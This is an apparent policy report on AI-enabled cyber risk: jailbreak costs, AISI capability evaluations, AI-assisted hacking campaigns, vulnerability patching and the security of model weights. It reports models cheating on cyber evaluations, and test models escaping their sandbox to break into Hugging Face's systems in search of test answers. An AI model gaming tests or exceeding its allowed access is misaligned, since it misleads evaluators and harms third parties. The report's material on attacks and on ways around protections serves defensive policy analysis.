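Testers could keep copies of complete AI systems, with their filters, and attack each of them with the best models available to attackers in successive years. Every attacker would have the same requests, the same amount of human help and the same freedom to adapt. The testers would record the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak. With invented figures, two years of results might look like this:

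| Attacker's model | Best safeguards of 2026 | Best safeguards of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Best available in 2026 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Best available in 2027 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

Breaking the 2026 safeguards costs a quarter as much when the attacker uses a newer model, as Panfilov and colleagues would expect. But breaking the newest safeguards with the newest attacker costs $25,000, slightly more than the $20,000 it cost the year before. Developers have more than kept up with stronger attackers, which fits AISI's experience with the best-protected systems.

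The testers would need several systems from each year, since FAR.AI's results show how much developers differ, and they would need to include attackers trained specially for jailbreaking. If nobody broke a system within the budget, they could report only that breaking it would cost more than that. A developer could test how much a model's own ability affects how hard it is to break by giving a weaker and a stronger model the same filters and safety training.

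Developers would have to cooperate, because they routinely replace old filters and withdraw old models. AISI already works with several developers and could ask them for the old versions. A regulator would then look at how the cost changed when both sides used their newest models. If the cost rose from $20,000 to $25,000, as in the example, new models could keep passing a test against up-to-date attackers, but a model approved in 2026 would need retesting or better safeguards. If the cost fell to $2,000, even new models would be getting easier to jailbreak, and a test that still used a 2026 attacker would not reveal it.

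## How much does AI help attackers and defenders of computer systems?

Attackers use AI to break into computer systems as well as to jailbreak other models. The owners of those systems also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The important question for a regulator, as with jailbreaks, is which side gains faster.

During 2026, AI models became much better at attacking test networks, and criminals and spies used AI to steal data from many organisations. Defenders used AI to find software flaws at a record rate. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and there is less evidence that AI has sped up those steps.

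### Cyber time horizons

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI describes how it measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete on its own. Each task requires the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's results on all the tasks, it calculates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, so it should succeed at 80% of similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

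The threshold is high because an attack usually has many steps. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and cannot retry completes ten steps in a row 11% of the time. At 50% per step, it does so 0.1% of the time. Attackers can often retry, though, so a model may be useful to them on tasks well beyond its 80% horizon.

AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results from different dates comparable. It fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year.

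Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

The growth before those two models is better established. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research nonprofit that tests models on software engineering. The exact horizons are less certain, because the experts' estimates could be wrong and other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones AISI timed. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations,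 so a high score does not always reflect hacking skill.

### How the token limit affects the trend

The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models look weaker than they are. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly two to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

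Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. How fast attackers seem to be improving therefore depends on how much computing they can afford, which increases as computing gets cheaper.

More computing helps most where a model can check its own results, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. That may favour attackers, because they can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving well before reaching its usual computing limit.

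### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's short tasks test separate skills. AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can combine those skills to plan and carry out a whole attack.

| Simulated network | Conditions | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended, with a planted weakness; the model starts with access to the network | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
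| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended; the model starts with access to the network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no planted weakness, but nobody watching for intruders | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The results for the first two networks come from a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested before. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Both networks lacked active defences, so the results do not show how well the models would do against a company that monitors its systems.

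Zero Energy was meant to be harder. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected it to remain difficult for some time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

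At that price, an amateur in RAND's lowest class, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for five runs. But the amateur would also need a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, which AISI switched off for the test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. Automated controls protected the network, but no security team could respond. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in. AISI considers the result a minimum because it did not try to find the limit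 of what the models can do.

GPT-6 Astra's progress was less complete on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the categories are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

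### Attacks by real groups

Attacks on real organisations show what AI-assisted attackers achieve when someone may be trying to stop them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out many stages of its attacks with little human help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

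Guru and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, also studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

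Most of these users wanted help with preparation. For example, 560 of them (67%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, more users with low or moderate skill used Claude to help with live attacks.

A user's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the differences in the other parts of the score. The number of attack techniques a user tried was no better a predictor. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users tried more than 30. The group stood out because of how it had organised Claude to work through an attack on its own.

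Some of the people who get the most help from AI are not experienced professionals, so a regulator that worried only about such professionals would overlook them. This is a problem for any definition that ranks attackers by expertise, as RAND's classes partly do.

The study shows that skill is a poor guide to how much attackers get out of AI, but it does not show that a beginner with AI is as dangerous as an expert with AI. Guru and colleagues designed the score to show which cases deserve attention, and it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A spy agency with excellent tools of its own might get a low score because it needed little help from Claude, even if its attacks were very dangerous. Skilled attackers are probably also better at avoiding a ban, which would leave them out of the data.

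### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Later cases suggest that small groups can now do a lot of damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One attacker, whom Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

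Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also attacked a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another breach, they went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

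Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication is no longer much evidence of who is behind it. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims, in campaigns that Anthropic believes would have required many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, a lone attacker can increasingly do work that RAND's scale assigns to a team.

These are Anthropic's most notable cases, so they do not show how often AI helps attackers this much. Nobody can observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. None of the cyber operations used the company's Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This may be because the safeguards worked or because Anthropic missed some misuse. The attackers achieved these results with models less capable than the best available.

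### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models broke into a company's systems without any human attacker. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped their isolated test environment and got into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026).

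OpenAI said the models lacked the safeguards of its public products. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident shows what the best models can do to a real network, but few attackers could have used anything similar at the time.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes much of the break-in to exposed login credentials for automated services, and considers only the attacker's speed and independence new. It recommends familiar remedies, such as giving each service as little access as possible and replacing credentials often.

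Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* places the incident within a wider jump in ability. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's cybersecurity index. This fits AISI's finding about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although Epoch's index uses different tests. Epoch noted that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled who could use models this strong. But security experts interviewed for Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected open models to be able to repeat the attack within months.

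Notes by Lex reports that Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the break-in, but commercial models blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model instead. A filter often cannot distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Safeguards strict enough to stop criminals can therefore slow defenders, unless developers give trusted defenders separate access.

### What defenders have gained

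Defenders have an advantage that the attack cases do not show. They can search their own source code for flaws before they release the software. One fix can then protect every user, while an attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

AI has made the search for software flaws much more productive. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by November 13, 2026. (CVE is the public catalogue of software flaws, and an entry in it is also called a CVE.) Another count was slightly lower, at 97,664, but that was still about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's own programme, Glasswing, accounted for only 442 entries, or about 0.5%, so many other companies and researchers must also be using AI to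 find flaws.

Software makers have fixed many of these flaws. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the volume. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker with a similar model might have found later.

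According to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited about 1.4% of published flaws, and that share has stayed steady. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1% in July for flaws that AI discovered. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, for the time being, AI was helping people more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

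If this continued, defenders could gain an advantage over attackers. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and fixing one removes it permanently. Developers who search thoroughly before each release could leave attackers fewer and fewer flaws to find, as long as new code does not add flaws faster than AI removes old ones.

### Why a steady share is weak evidence

When the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit grows with the total. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the 48,150 flaws published in 2025, they used about 670. The same share of 100,222 flaws is about 1,400. If AI had mostly added minor flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen.

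Even this comparison is unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones. More organisations can now add flaws to the public catalogue, so the published total grows partly for administrative reasons that do not affect known exploitation. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws from October, so the share exploited may turn out to be higher than it now looks.

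The lists of exploited flaws also have gaps. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. VulnCheck put decoy copies of it online. Attackers began to exploit newly published flaws within 24 hours, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. None of these flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

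The number of published exploits is also a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, close to its total for all of 2025. AI was behind much of the increase. But *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that reviewers most often rejected entries on the code-sharing site GitHub because they contained no exploit code, so some of the apparent growth in attack tools is only AI-written text.

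### Finding, fixing and installing

After finding a flaw, defenders still have to get it fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found, which VulnCheck reviewed critically in November. The ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed. This leaves a very large gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed, though the true share fixed may be higher if Anthropic updates the ledger slowly, and a flaw that only the software's maintainers know about is less dangerous than a public one.

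Finding and fixing software flaws happen at different speeds because different people do them. Anyone with enough money can run many copies of a model in parallel to search for flaws, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A small group of maintainers, who may be volunteers, usually has to fix it. They have to confirm the report, change the code without breaking anything else, test the result and release it. AI can help with much of this, but somebody has to take responsibility for the change.

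Suppose the maintainers of a program receive reports of 20 flaws a month and can fix all of them. If AI doubles the number they can fix to 40 but raises the number reported to 100, their backlog grows by 60 flaws a month. An attacker with a similar model may find some of those flaws independently.

Installing the fix can take longer still. Every organisation that uses the software must install it, and a hospital or factory may have to test the new version and schedule a shutdown first. Some devices rarely get updates. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. As Lee found with Firefox, an open-weight model can turn such fixes into working exploits before users have installed them.

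The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), so AI can save attackers only a few more days on most exploited flaws. It could save several weeks for an organisation that takes a month to install a fix.

Organisations cannot install every patch at once, so they also have to choose which flaws to fix first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed and how much an attack would harm the business, instead of relying on severity scores alone. If only about 1.4% of flaws are ever exploited, organisations that choose well can prevent most attacks by fixing a small share of flaws. However, attackers may start exploiting those flaws before anyone knows which ones they are.

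### Whether attackers have the advantage for now

Some officials expect AI to favour attackers in the near future. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, made in September 2026. He argued that attacks suit automation because an attacker gets a clear signal of success, whereas a defender often cannot tell whether an action has made a system safer. A failed attack may also do the attacker no harm, but a bad fix or a wrongly blocked connection can shut down the defender's own business. A person therefore has to approve each defensive action, which takes away much of AI's speed.

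This account convincingly explains why defence is hard to automate in live systems, and it agrees with AISI's finding that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work. It applies less to finding and fixing flaws before release, when developers can test a change without risking anyone's business. Chismon also compares how freely each side can use AI, so the argument supports a temporary advantage for attackers more than a permanent one. The NCSC is building its own system of AI agents, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks.

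In September, and again in early November, officials had seen record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks or exploitation. On November 24, however, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributed the rise largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The rise began soon after GLM-5.3's weights were released, but the timing alone does not show that this model caused it.

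These reports are compatible, because attackers may have used AI for work they previously did by hand. The number of AI-assisted attacks could then rise without a similar rise in the total. The NCSC's experts also found that the attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. But the NCSC warned that future tools could be harder to detect.

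After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations can follow that advice for all their systems, but a frontier AI developer has far more money and expertise than most.

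The NCSC predicts in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale, but will probably not change their goals. This gives some support to both kinds of definition, since AI would change what attackers can do more than what they want.

### Data that would settle the balance

The most useful measurement would record, for each flaw, both when attackers first had a working exploit and when each affected machine received the fix. Researchers could then add up the time that machines spent exposed.

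Exposure to attack can fall even when attackers get faster, if defenders speed up enough. Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 servers. In 2026, an exploit appears on the third day, when 400 servers are still unpatched, and they stay unpatched for another 20 days on average. That makes 8,000 server-days of exposure. For a similar flaw in 2027, the exploit appears on the first day, when 700 servers are unpatched, but they stay unpatched for only another five days on average, so exposure falls to 3,500 server-days. Even if attackers exploited twice as many flaws of this kind in 2027, total exposure would be 7,000 server-days, still less than in 2026.

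This would not cover attacks that use stolen passwords or unpublished flaws. To measure those, governments would need to know what share of organisations suffer a serious break-in each year, using the same reporting rules every year. Investigators would also have to record whether the attackers used AI, which victims often cannot tell. Much of the current evidence comes from AI companies' reports of misuse they caught on their own services, and these companies see little of what attackers do with open-weight models.

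Experiments could isolate the effect of AI. Testers could stage the same attack on a realistic network with a live security team, giving AI to neither side, only the attackers, only the defenders, and both. If the attackers succeeded in 20% of runs without AI and 35% when both sides had it, AI would have helped the attackers more than the defenders on that network. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. It also plans to test separately whether models can break in from outside and what they can do once inside, which would remove the uncertainty that the setup mistake caused in Zero Energy.

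A regulator of frontier AI would need these figures for organisations like the ones it licenses, because national averages would not show how AI affects those organisations in particular. AI could make the average hospital or small business less safe while a developer that installs fixes within hours and searches its own code with the best models becomes harder to break into. The opposite could also happen, because a developer's models attract well-funded attackers who rarely target small businesses.

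## Can model weights be protected from attackers who use AI?

Spy agencies have good reason to want a frontier model's weights, because a stolen copy can't be taken back, has no filters or monitoring, and can help with the next attack. In December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could reliably keep out a capable state, according to press accounts of their security reviews. Anthropic says much the same about itself. Some protections should work almost as well against attackers who use AI as against those who don't, but the strongest of these also slow the developer's own research.

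### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can bypass any restriction on who may use it. For example, the public model Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's second Risk Report. A thief who copied the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

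Theft can also give outsiders a model that no customer can use. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, though with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Because outsiders have no access to an unreleased model, they would have to break in before they could jailbreak it or train a rival on its outputs.

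Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best public models in cybersecurity, so a thief who takes the new model on its first day is nine or ten months ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight models. The thief can keep the copy permanently, but has to steal a newer model before the other attackers catch up in order to stay ahead. The stolen model can help with the next theft. Running the stolen model also requires powerful computers, which favours states and wealthy groups.

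Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Breaking into a product does not by itself give attackers the model's weights. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not rate the danger of AI-assisted hacking separately, because offensive hacking is not one of the four threats they assess.

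### The reviews reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, a level that should stop criminal syndicates but not skilled state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report. The rating applies to the companies, not particular models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*), and a company may guard its newest model better than its older ones.

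Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt a precise rating, because outside reviewers miss both secret controls and secret weaknesses, and the true level could be higher or lower. But the objection does little to rebut the warning about states, since Anthropic excludes sophisticated state attackers from the scope of its protections. A rating slightly below SL3 would also fit ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders, while SL3 covers them.

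Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that neither company was fully at SL3. Rosen thinks they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give employees less access (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to. Rosen's proposed security measures could slow the development of new models, but a legal requirement would at least apply to the companies' competitors too.

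### Anthropic's two Risk Reports

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again puts two kinds of attacker out of scope for ASL-3: sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who can combine new zero-day exploits. The company wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop them. Its first Risk Report, from February, excluded them because stopping them would take more investment in security than Anthropic had yet made.

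In 2025 the company had excluded state programmes on the grounds that the model would probably not make them much more dangerous. A regulator should treat the two reasons differently. If a stolen model would add little to what a state can do, the exclusion reflects a low risk, but if the developer can't stop the state, the risk could be high.

Both Risk Reports list the same ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, physical login keys and central monitoring. Anthropic may have strengthened all ten between February and August, but outsiders can't tell. It redacted details of one control in February and caveats on six in August. The public version does not identify which six, as rud.is notes.

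The August report also gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder. One is that Anthropic has more places to defend, because it runs its models on new computers from several providers whose security varies. The weights have to be readable, at least briefly, on any machine that runs the model, so encryption alone cannot protect them there. In October Anthropic added physical security at data centres to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, because it was building more data centres of its own.

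Second, Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences, because AI models are advancing faster than security practice. Its main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 3.5-fold between October 2026 and that date. Defences don't have to improve by the same factor, since better hacking doesn't help against every control. But Anthropic says it cannot guarantee how well its protections will work against future attackers, and a licence with an actor-based definition would require that guarantee.

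The third reason is that stealing the weights is more attractive when it becomes harder to get a model without safeguards in other ways. People who wanted Claude without safeguards could once hope to get something close to it through an ordinary account, but Anthropic is checking its customers more carefully and making it harder to train rival models on Claude's outputs. A regulator that makes developers restrict access should therefore also ask for better weight security.

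### Using a model without stealing it

People can use a model without authorisation even if they don't steal its weights. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced a planned release of the model to a limited number of companies. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Bloomberg's source said the group was not using the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor.

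The August Risk Report describes contractors at data-labelling companies who exploited a flaw to obtain a login key for several models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The Next Web describes what may be the same incident, since both accounts involve an outside vendor in April, and reports that nobody took any weights.

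No developer could end a weight theft in 90 minutes, because the thief runs the copy on their own machines. The contractors also had to send their requests to Anthropic's model, so the company could look for records of what they did. Two weeks of access can still be enough to do damage, because a hacker could use the time to find software flaws that would remain useful after the access ended.

The vendors were also part of a much larger lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. Outside companies had vetted these people, often poorly. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it admitted that someone planning harm could probably have got a job at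 one of the vendors. Such a person would have needed no hacking skill, so AI would have made little difference.

### Training a rival on a model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, using the other model's answers as examples. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They thought the Chinese government probably knew, but presented no direct evidence that it was directing the distillation.

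Distillation depends more on collecting many answers than on hacking skill. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese developers had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange over 16 million messages with Claude. That is about 670 messages per account, which would not look unusual for a single busy customer, so the model's developer has to notice that the accounts belong together.

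A distilled model is usually weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the companies distilling American models could not reproduce their full capabilities but could sell similar models more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Distillation also takes time, because the companies have to collect the original model's answers and train on them. An attacker who steals the weights gets the original model's full capabilities immediately.

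Distillation may still help ordinary attackers more than theft does. The advisory accuses Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Z.ai of using billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both companies publish leading open-weight models. If those models gained some of their hacking ability from American ones, criminals everywhere can now download it, whereas a state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself. It is unclear how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, because their developers also do their own research.

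Anthropic tries to make Claude's outputs less useful for training by summarising some of the model's working before customers see it. To test this, it trained other models on real transcripts and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the defences covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

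### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. Spies have shown interest in AI companies, though. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and would probably continue to do so. An earlier RAND study counted 40 ways to steal weights and found evidence that attackers already use these kinds of attack, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

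The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence that criminals have not stolen weights than that states have not. Criminals who stole weights would probably demand a ransom, sell copies or publish them, and any of these could reveal the theft. A state could use its copy in secret for years, and the developer might not notice the theft because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that criminals had stolen a frontier model this year, and an 80% chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft would lower the estimate to about 2%. If the chance of a theft by a state was also 10%, but such a theft had only a 20% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

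Anthropic has sometimes been slow to notice other problems, which is a reason for caution. The gap in its biology filters lasted eleven months, partly because the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, discusses incidents in Anthropic's own tests of its models. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. None of these cases involved weights, which Anthropic guards more closely than test records. But the company concluded from the filter gap that it was more likely to have other undetected problems of this kind.

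The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the Chinese companies have not stolen weights. According to CyberScoop, the three agencies wrote that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. A company that had Claude's weights would have less reason to run thousands of fake accounts. But a Chinese intelligence agency might have weights that it doesn't share with companies.

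### Protections that depend less on the attacker's skill

If AI makes attackers more skilled, developers should rely more on protections that skill does little to defeat. The kinds of protection in use differ a lot in how much skill helps an attacker defeat them. Nobody has measured these differences, so the last column below is a judgement.

| Kind of protection | What the attacker has to overcome | How much AI helps the attacker |
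|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | The time it takes to copy a very large file | Little, unless the attacker can switch off the limit |
| Networks with no outside connection | Physical distance, or the loyalty of staff and suppliers | Little for remote hackers |
| Physical login keys | Not having the key | Little, since a more convincing fake message doesn't help |
| Approval by a second employee | A second person's judgement | Somewhat, because AI can help to deceive people |
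| Short login sessions | A deadline | Somewhat, because AI works faster |
| Approved software only; separate internal networks | The software that enforces the rule | A lot, if AI finds flaws in that software |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | The risk that someone notices | A lot, though AI also helps the people watching |

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 18.5 days, regardless of the thief's skill or resources. The developer can set such a limit on the machines that hold the weights and still send out the model's text, which takes up far less space.

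The developer still has to notice the attack within those 18.5 days. If it needed three months, as in the April incident, the limit would have to be about 2 megabits per second. An attacker who controls the software that enforces the limit could remove the limit, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4. The limit has to cover every site where the weights are stored, including cloud companies' sites.

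Other protections lose some of their value as attackers get faster. Anthropic makes employees with special privileges log in again every hour so that a stolen login soon stops working. If AI lets an intruder do ten hours of work in one, a one-hour limit protects only as well as a ten-hour limit did before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI is more dangerous because it increases attackers' speed and reach across all stages of an attack than because it helps with exploits. Strengthening only the controls that stop exploits would therefore be a mistake.

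A remote hacker cannot reach a network that has no outside connection. The attacker then needs an employee, a supplier or physical access to the building. AI can help to write a job application or identify an employee who might take a bribe, but somebody still has to take the risk of entering the building. OpenAI and Anthropic have prepared for such attempts by hiring people from US intelligence agencies, and some of Anthropic's recruits watch for risks among its own staff. Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab's building.

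### Tests that would show whether SL4 is reachable

Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading states, once AI can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027, several months before the target date for its main security goal.

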